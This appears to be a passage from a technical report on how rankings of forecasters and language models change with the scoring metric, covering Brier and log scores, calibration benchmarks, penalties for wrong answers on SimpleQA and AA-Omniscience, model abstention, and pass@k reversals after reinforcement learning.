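ASSA beats MCSTAT on the Brier score but comes last on the log score, where its score is infinite. This means that ASSA at least once gave a probability of zero to something that then happened, and one such forecast is enough to rank it below any model that never does this. The Murphy curves also cross over a wider range of thresholds, with MCSTAT doing better up to about 30% and ASSA doing better above 50%.

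These two forecasts resemble A and B. MCSTAT was better at separating flare days from quiet ones, but its probabilities were further from the observed frequencies. If both sets of probabilities were corrected to match those frequencies, the Brier scores would be about 0.159 for MCSTAT and 0.176 for ASSA, which would put MCSTAT ahead. These corrected scores are slightly optimistic because the calculation uses the same days to correct the forecasts and to score them.

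Whether an infinite penalty makes sense depends on how the forecast is used. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score treats it as "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. That seems harsh when the forecast is for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but an insurer of rare disasters might care a great deal about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. Loveday and colleagues recommend choosing a score whose weights match the thresholds that matter to the forecasts' users.

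### Is there a best forecaster whatever the score?

Under ideal conditions, one forecaster can do at least as well as another under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues cite a theorem showing that this holds when both make perfect use of what they know and the first knows everything that the second knows.

The economist Andrew Patton pointed out in 2015 that real forecasts hardly ever meet these conditions. Forecasters misjudge their evidence, and when two are compared, each usually knows something the other does not. Their ranking can then depend on the score, and which of them is better may depend on how the forecasts will be used. Some imperfect forecasts still beat others whatever the score; for example, NOAA's flare forecasts beat ASSA's.

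Patton concluded that whoever asks for forecasts should name the exact score that will decide the comparison. Ehm and colleagues agree when forecasters are rewarded for their results. But they note that a national weather centre serves many users, whose costs may be unknown or confidential, so it can't name one score that suits them all. It can still publish the whole curve, so that each user can look up the relevant threshold.

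### Scoring a model's confidence in its own answers

A and B forecast rain on the same days, but in many tests of language models, each model answers a question and then estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. Two models that give different answers are therefore forecasting different events. A model that is always wrong and always gives its answers a 0% chance of being correct gets a perfect Brier score of 0. This can't happen with rain, because giving rain 0% is the same as giving dry weather 100%.

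Less extreme cases are also misleading. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random and gives 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. B gets the same score, although it is right three times as often. The Brier score measures how well a model distinguishes its own right answers from its wrong ones, and having more right answers does not in itself improve a model's score.

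A different calculation does give that credit. Suppose people use an answer if the model's confidence is above their threshold θ and otherwise ignore it. A right answer that they use gains them 2(1 − θ), a wrong one loses them 2θ, and an ignored answer is worth nothing. Averaged equally over all thresholds, the benefit is simply

accuracy − Brier score.

The always-wrong model now scores 0, the random guesser 0.06, B 0.56 and A 0.60. If the figures for A and B came from answers to general-knowledge questions, A would therefore be the more useful model on this measure, despite its worse Brier score. People who only use answers with at least 90% confidence would still be better off with B, because they would ignore all of B's answers but use all of A's, a fifth of which are wrong.

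Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tested open models on five sets of questions. On 600 factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B got 38.7% right and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B got 21.4%. The researchers measured confidence in several ways, including generating ten answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the first.

| Measure of confidence | Brier score, 72B | Brier score, 7B | Accuracy − Brier, 72B | Accuracy − Brier, 7B |
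|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.446 | 0.533 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

When confidence is measured by how much a model's answers agree with one another, the larger model is far more accurate but has the worse Brier score. The smaller model's many wrong answers often disagreed, so its confidence in them was low and they added little to its Brier score. The larger model scores higher on accuracy minus the Brier score with both measures of confidence. Where this difference is negative, people who trusted the model's confidence would, on average, have done better to ignore its answers.

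Yang and colleagues are mainly concerned with almost the opposite problem, that higher accuracy alone can improve a model's Brier score. If two models assign 100% confidence to every answer, the one with more right answers gets the better score, even though both express confidence in the same way. They therefore adjusted for accuracy before comparing calibration. The adjustment changed the winner in 265 of 720 comparisons, and 122 of these changes held up in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions. These reversals are between raw and adjusted calibration scores, so they don't measure how often the more accurate model has the worse Brier score.

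The adjustment they recommend as the default can also create a reversal by itself. It gives more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers and less to its right ones, until its accuracy matches that of the weaker model. Suppose the stronger model says 80% and is right 80% of the time, while the weaker one says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their raw Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.24. After reweighting, the stronger model's score is

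0.60 × 0.20² + 0.40 × 0.80² = 0.28,

so it now loses to 0.24. Its 80% was correct for its own answers, but the adjustment scores it as if only 60% of them were right. Another of the paper's methods compares the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and it would keep the stronger model ahead here. Many of the models in the study were badly overconfident, so this example may not explain most of the 265 changes, but the count is not a good estimate of how often raw scores mislead.

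### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models had to state the probability that their answer was correct. Some questions were solvable, such as calculations, while others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

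The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of its answers right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.0% right but had the best Brier score, 0.103. However, Gemini's Brier score also rounds to 0.103, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.006 for Opus and 0.012 for Gemini, so the two models effectively tied on the Brier score. Opus did do better on a separate measure of calibration, scoring 0.059 to Gemini's 0.115.

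A comparison between two other Anthropic models looks more like a real reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 70.8% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0%, but Sonnet 4.6 had a much better Brier score (0.145 versus 0.183). The difference in Brier score is more than ten times the variation between runs. However, the difference in accuracy is less than four questions out of 200, so Sonnet 4.5 may not be the more accurate model.

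Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who always states 25% confidence. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 69.4% of its answers right but had a Brier score of 0.213. That score is a reason to distrust its stated confidence, but not to replace its answers with random guesses. Accuracy minus the Brier score is 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.06 for the guesser. This difference also separates the two models that tied, with 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.66 for Opus 4.6.

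Test designers could avoid the problem by asking for a probability for each of the four options and scoring all of them. Every model would then forecast the same four events per question, and a model that gave the correct option a low probability would lose points for it.

### Prophet Arena: forecasts, calibration and profit

In Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark, every model forecasts the same events. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) took these events from Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens. Each model received the same news and market prices, then gave its probabilities. The results cover 1,367 events settled before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports.

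The benchmark ranks models by Brier score, calibration error and average return. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency across groups of forecasts with similar probabilities. Average return is the money that comes back per dollar bet on whichever side of each market is underpriced according to the model's forecast, so a return of 1 means breaking even.

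Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score. Suppose two events have true probabilities of 90% and 10%. A forecaster who says 50% for both has no calibration error, since half of such events happen on average, but has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% has a calibration error of 0.1 but a much better expected Brier score of 0.10.

A better Brier score does not guarantee a higher profit either. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and a contract on it costs $0.50. One model forecasts 0.45 and another forecasts 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are

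0.45: 0.6 × 0.55² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.2625

0.9: 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.90² = 0.33

The forecast of 0.45 is closer to the truth and has the better, lower score. But it is below the price, so the first model bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The second model bets on the event and gains 10 cents. (The paper's own version of this proof subtracts these scores from 1 and still calls the results Brier scores, so there the better forecast has the "higher" one.)

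The profit depends only on which side of the market price a forecast falls. In terms of the Murphy diagram, the bet evaluates each forecast at a single threshold, the market price, while the Brier score averages over all thresholds. A trader can therefore make money with badly exaggerated forecasts, as long as they are usually on the right side of the price.

The table shows the five models the paper highlights and a baseline that uses the market price as its forecast. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

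| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |

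Claude Sonnet 4 ranks third of the five models by Brier score, first by calibration error and second by return. Grok-4 ranks second by Brier score but fourth by return. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The Brier intervals of GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all overlap, and the only return intervals that do not overlap are those of GPT-5 and Llama-4-Scout. Calibration error has no published intervals, and the gap between first and third place is 0.002. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, especially since all five forecast the same events, but the order of the top models is still very uncertain.

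Llama-4-Scout's last place on the Brier score is much clearer. The five models also ranked in the same order by Brier score when the researchers cut the share of sports events to a quarter, which suggests that the mix of topics did not determine the ranking.

In the full table of 24 forecasters, the market price ranks third by Brier score but 19th by calibration error. Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest return and ranks tenth by Brier score, but its return is uncertain (0.982 ± 0.093). Perhaps the best candidate for a real reversal is the pair of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Scout, at the bottom of the table. DeepSeek-R1 has a far worse Brier score (0.303 to 0.219) but a higher return (0.884 to 0.805), and their return intervals overlap only slightly. Still, 24 forecasters make 276 pairs, so a gap of this size could easily appear in one of them by chance.

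## What happens to a ranking when wrong answers cost points?

Most benchmarks don't collect probabilities from models, so nobody can compute a Brier score from the results. A model can still express doubt by declining to answer. Under plain accuracy, declining scores the same as a wrong answer, but when wrong answers lose points, a model that declines when unsure can rank above one that guesses.

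### When a guess is worth making

The simplest metric of this kind is

score = share correct − L × share wrong,

where L is the penalty for a wrong answer and an abstention scores 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it p − L(1 − p) on average. That is more than 0 only when

p > L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
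| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

On a test with four options per question, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer cancels the expected gain from guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that some standardized exams have long used negative marking to discourage blind guessing.

The penalty L is equivalent to the decision threshold θ of the previous section. Someone who uses an answer only when it has a better than 75% chance of being right treats a wrong answer as three times as bad as a right one is good. A benchmark with a fixed L therefore scores every model for users with one particular threshold, while the Brier score averages over all thresholds.

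For frozen outputs, a model's score starts at its accuracy when L is 0 and falls in a straight line as L rises. The more wrong answers it has, the faster it falls. Two straight lines cross at most once, so if model A has more right answers than B and no more wrong ones, A wins at every penalty. If A has more of both, B overtakes it when L exceeds

(A's share correct − B's share correct) / (A's share wrong − B's share wrong).

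### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, most of which had led GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to give a false answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). OpenAI later used the test to compare two of its smaller models. The last three rows are calculated from the published shares using the formula above.

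| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with L = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Score with L = 0.25 | 5 | 16 |
| Score with L = 1 | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy but has 49 points more wrong answers, so any penalty above 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04, reverses the order. If OpenAI used all 4,326 questions, o4-mini gave about 87 more right answers and about 2,120 more wrong ones. To prefer it, a user would have to think one extra right answer worth more than 24 extra wrong ones. Since OpenAI rounded the percentages, the true break-even penalty could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, but all of these are tiny.

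With a penalty of 1, both models score below a program that replies "I don't know" to everything. gpt-5-thinking-mini beats that program only if the penalty is below 0.85, and o4-mini does so only if the penalty is below 0.32.

### Three measures and three leaders

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, reports three measures side by side. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health and programming. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't say by how much. If a model gives c correct and i incorrect answers to n questions, then

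accuracy = c/n

net score = 100 × (c − i)/n

hallucination rate = i/(n − c).

The net score is the formula above with a penalty of 1, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is over 50%. Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct.

When the test came out in November 2025, each measure had a different leader. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus the highest net score and Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest hallucination rate. The net scores in this table can be calculated from the other two columns.

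| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 |

Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had the better net score, because it got about 22% of the questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. GPT-5 would lead if the penalty were below about 0.83 points per wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues think their penalty may be too harsh. A model that never answered would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, and they suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point. With that penalty, GPT-5 would have beaten Haiku by about 14 to 5.

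Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the questions. In early November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* again had a different leader on each of three metrics: Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon on net score (54) and Gemini 4 Argon on hallucination rate (4%). Fable's net score was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. Fable and Carbon would therefore tie if the penalty for each wrong answer were roughly 0.5 points, and Fable would lead if it were lower. Argon made few errors but was not in the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

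### Why a knowledgeable model can have a high hallucination rate

The same figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69% for Fable, the most accurate model on the list, since wrong answers made up 22 of the 32 points it did not get right. An accurate model can have a high rate because the rate leaves out correct answers, so its denominator shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong and skips 2, while another gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and skips 40. Their hallucination rates are 80% and 50%, although the first model made a fifth as many mistakes.

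The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes something up when it doesn't have the right answer. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. Under that definition, the two figures couldn't add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 142%. The model actually got about 40% of the questions wrong, which is 88% of the 46% it didn't answer correctly.

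A model can also get a very low rate by answering very few questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier table from Artificial Analysis.

The shrinking denominator also affects the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Fable at its current accuracy would gain slightly more from replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" than with the right answer. On one question in a hundred, switching to "I don't know" would raise its index by 0.16 points, and switching to the right answer would raise it by 0.15.

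### Does the winner know more or guess less?

o4-mini's higher accuracy on SimpleQA is weak evidence that it knows more. gpt-5-thinking-mini skipped 52% of the questions, and it would have drawn level by guessing right on just 4% of those. The reversal under a penalty isn't evidence that gpt-5-thinking-mini knows more either, because o4-mini might have done as well if it had held back its least certain answers.

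But the models probably differ in more than how often they guess. If o4-mini had withheld half of its answers at random, it would have lost right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so still only 24% of the answers it gave would have been right. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% of the answers it gave right. Either it could have answered more questions correctly than its accuracy shows, or it was good at skipping questions it would have got wrong.

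The net score on AA-Omniscience combines knowledge and caution in the same way. Anthropic's lead at launch came from low hallucination rates. When Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record to accuracy instead.

One way to isolate knowledge is to make every model guess. The research group Epoch AI does this when it runs SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. Since August 27, 2026, its prompt has included the line "This is a guessing game, not a test" and a statement that wrong answers carry no penalty. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that when the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku therefore couldn't have scored above 18%, even if every answer it gave was correct. Epoch AI tried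 nine instructions on 12 models before choosing the new wording, which cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1% among the models it re-tested. Epoch AI also retired the old scores.

Models now guess at roughly equal rates, so a gap in accuracy reflects much more of what they can recall. But the test no longer measures whether a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Haiku often answers ordinary questions with "I don't know", and for some purposes that is the most useful thing about it. A forced guess can also be right by luck, particularly when there are few plausible answers.

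Google's official score for the same test is meant to credit both abilities. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which equals 2c/(n + m), where m is the number of questions attempted. On this score, gpt-5-thinking-mini would beat o4-mini by 29.7% to 24.1% on the original SimpleQA. The score also has an implicit guessing threshold, equal to half its current value. A model gains on average by attempting a question if its chance of being right is above that threshold, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would gain by guessing whenever its chance is better than 15%. The threshold can never exceed 50%, which makes this score unsuitable for users who need to be 90% sure.

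### Do models adjust when told the penalty?

It seems fair to tell a model how its answers will be scored. A student who knows that wrong answers lose points will leave more blanks. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) put the points for right, wrong and refused answers into the prompt of a multiple-choice test. Its settings ranged from 1 point gained for a right answer and 8 lost for a wrong one to 8 gained and 1 lost. If a refusal scores 0, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 89% in the first case and above 11% in the second. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so in the second case it gains points on average.

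According to a later review in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the models in that experiment refused more often as the penalty grew, but not as often as they should have. They did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

In other experiments, models barely adjusted to the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On school mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that got 90% right and 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 if it always abstained.

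Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, ten models kept answering at penalties of 10 or more, although many reported considerable doubt. The researchers then counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty. This improved all ten scores, which were scaled to the size of the penalty, but none rose above zero, the score for never answering.

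The rule also changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash fell from first to joint fifth, and GPT-5-nano rose from fourth to first. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was only 51%, against 89% for Gemini, so the rule probably withheld its answers to nearly every question. Gemini was far better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but at such high penalties this helped Gemini less than low stated confidence helped GPT-5-nano.

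In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models' stated confidence helped predict which questions they would decline, in all four models tested. But the stated penalty seems to have little effect on how confident they must be before they answer.

Moon tested this on open models, using a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t, so t = 0.75 is equivalent to L = 3. The main experiment covered 12 versions of four small models on 500 factual questions.

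| Prompt | Abstained at t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised abstention by about 70 percentage points. Raising the threshold had almost no effect and, without that sentence, slightly lowered abstention. With the sentence, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but the threshold also had little effect on four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with that prompt. When Moon reworded the rule, keeping the threshold at 75%, abstention ranged from 10% to 35%. It was 55% when the prompt didn't mention points and only allowed models to say they didn't know.

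A benchmark that states its penalty in one fixed wording may therefore rank models partly by how they react to that wording. Artificial Analysis (2026) now rotates ten phrasings of the "I don't know" option in a related test, AA-Omniscience-Decision. None of these experiments included the models that now lead AA-Omniscience, and newer models may follow a stated penalty better.

### What should a mistake cost?

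OpenAI argues that adding a few tests that penalize wrong answers won't be enough, because developers train for the main leaderboards, which reward lucky guesses. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes the same complaint about four of the best-known benchmarks, none of which gives credit for declining to answer. Errors usually do more harm than abstentions, because a person who gets a false answer may act on it, while one who gets "I don't know" can look the answer up.

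How much worse a wrong answer is than no answer depends on the task. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. As Artificial Analysis notes, an attempt that might not work can be useful in programming, where a test will often catch the error.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of one small model on hard mathematics problems, deducting a different number of points for wrong answers each time. The last three columns show the results rescored with three penalties.

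| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each copy scores highest under the penalty it was trained with. The middle copy outscores the other two at any penalty from about 0.2 to 7, so the exact value hardly matters for many purposes. The researchers also trained a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt, but it responded only weakly.

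Too large a penalty during training can also make a model stop answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) started with a model that got 70% of its answers right on school mathematics problems, for which the break-even penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With lower penalties, the model kept answering. At 2.9, it answered 94% of the time because training quickly raised its accuracy above the 75% it needed to break even. At about 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and within 80 training steps it stopped answering the training problems. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar collapse on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20.

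Errors in the answer key also limit how high the penalty can sensibly be. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed. If the key marked a perfect model wrong on all of them, the model would score 97% − L × 3%, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that never answers scores zero, so it would rank above the perfect model at any penalty above about 32, including a penalty of 100.

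Benchmarks can publish the shares of correct, wrong and abstained replies, as Ravikumar proposes, so that readers can apply the penalty that suits them. Someone still has to decide what counts as an abstention. On SimpleQA, a reply that contradicts the correct answer is wrong even if the model says it isn't sure. AA-Omniscience's grader is instructed to count a reply as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know and then suggests two names. Moon compared two ways of spotting abstentions in one reasoning model's replies. One counted 20% of the replies as abstentions and the other 1%.

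## Does the winner depend on how many attempts are allowed or how reliable a model must be?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When a benchmark gives each model several attempts, giving credit if any attempt succeeds favours a model that has some chance on nearly every task, while requiring every attempt to succeed favours a model that is dependable, even on fewer tasks.

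### Any attempt or every attempt

Suppose model A solves every task with probability 0.6, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | A, at least one succeeds | A, all succeed | B, on either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Model A scores higher with one attempt, and its lead grows if retries are allowed. If two attempts must both succeed, model B scores higher, and if all three must succeed, B leads 0.50 to 0.22.

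Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task that a model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the probability that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Extra attempts don't help B, because it always fails the same tasks.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. OpenAI researchers proposed the standard estimator in 2021 for programming tests. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

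1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With four attempts, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs and three contain the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 straight into the formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut tends to come out too low. The matching estimate for the stricter measure is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is 0 here because no pair contains two successes.

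Both estimates use the same stored attempts for every k up to n, so a change of winner between pass@1 and pass@100 is a reversal on frozen outputs. As in the section on partial credit, crossing curves show when such a reversal can happen. Here, each curve shows the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least t. If one model's curve is never below the other's, that model does at least as well on both measures for any number of attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) proves that, as k grows, the order under pass@k can change no more often than the curves cross.

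### Reinforcement learning against the base model

The best-known dispute about pass@k is over how a language model, called the base model, compares with the same model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the kinds of attempts that succeed become more likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of mathematics problems. They gave each model up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test. The versions trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the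 largest base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves using GRPO, a common training algorithm. They tested it throughout training on 821 olympiad-level problems and 500 easier ones from the MATH500 benchmark.

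| Training steps | Olympiad level, pass@1 | Olympiad level, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 training steps, the trained model scored 18 points higher than the base model on the olympiad-level problems when each was allowed one attempt, but 5 points lower when each was allowed 256.

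A small loss of probability can have this effect because many attempts magnify it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers its success rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%. The model's pass@1 on that problem drops by only one point, so large gains on other problems easily outweigh the drop in the average score.

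Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps a model find solutions it could already reach but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, improved results at every number of attempts.

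The paper's figures don't support the claim that the base model always comes out ahead. At 256 attempts, the six trained versions, each using a different algorithm, all beat the base model on MATH500, and three also beat it on the olympiad-level problems. These leads are between one and six problems, so they may well be noise.

### Were the base models just guessing?

In most mathematics tests, a program checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a lucky guess. Lucky guesses matter far more when the model gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

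Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing by reading solutions to problems that they rarely solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024 they could judge only six problems for each model, and found sound solutions to five from the base model and four from the trained one. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all of a program's tests.

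In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed pass@k so that an attempt succeeds only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. A smaller model judged the reasoning several times for each attempt. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

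The new metric made less difference on other tests. The trained model had no clear advantage on two easier tests, where the base model could solve most problems within a few attempts, and it did not improve on Minerva. The judge can also make mistakes. If it approves flawed reasoning, it favors the model that makes more lucky guesses. If it rejects sound reasoning because it is badly written, it may penalize the base model, whose answers are less tidy. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the judge's verdicts by hand on very difficult problems. Their result is good evidence that guessing inflated the base model's AIME scores, but lucky guesses can't easily explain the programming results.

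### Longer training and larger tests

Another reply was that the earlier models hadn't trained for long enough, or on varied enough problems. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and argued that it had learned to solve new problems. AceReason-Nemotron reported that its training improved pass@k even at 1,024 attempts.

Yang tested both models and two others on 1,060 competition problems that had been checked for overlap with one of the main training sets. Each model made 128 attempts per problem. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

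| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Where it clearly falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | First between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | First between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | Nowhere |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | Nowhere |

Longer training therefore did not prevent the reversal for ProRL, though neither of the two larger models showed a clear reversal. AceReason-Nemotron's small lead at 128 attempts could be due to chance.

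The losses came from a few problems. ProRL never solved 33 problems that its base model solved at least once, but it solved about 11 that the base model never did. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On the problems ProRL no longer solved, more than half of its attempts typically gave the same wrong answer.

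Zhou (2026) offers an explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. GRPO learns by comparing a small group of attempts at the same problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time, so there is nothing to reinforce. Training on other problems also changes the model and can eliminate the rare correct solution. Zhou tried keeping the model close to its base version on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Over three training runs, this outperformed ordinary GRPO both with one attempt and with many. The explanation is probably incomplete, because Yang found that training affected equally hard problems very differently. Of the 27 problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 attempts, ProRL never solved 12, but it typically solved the other 15 about seven times as often as the base model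 had.

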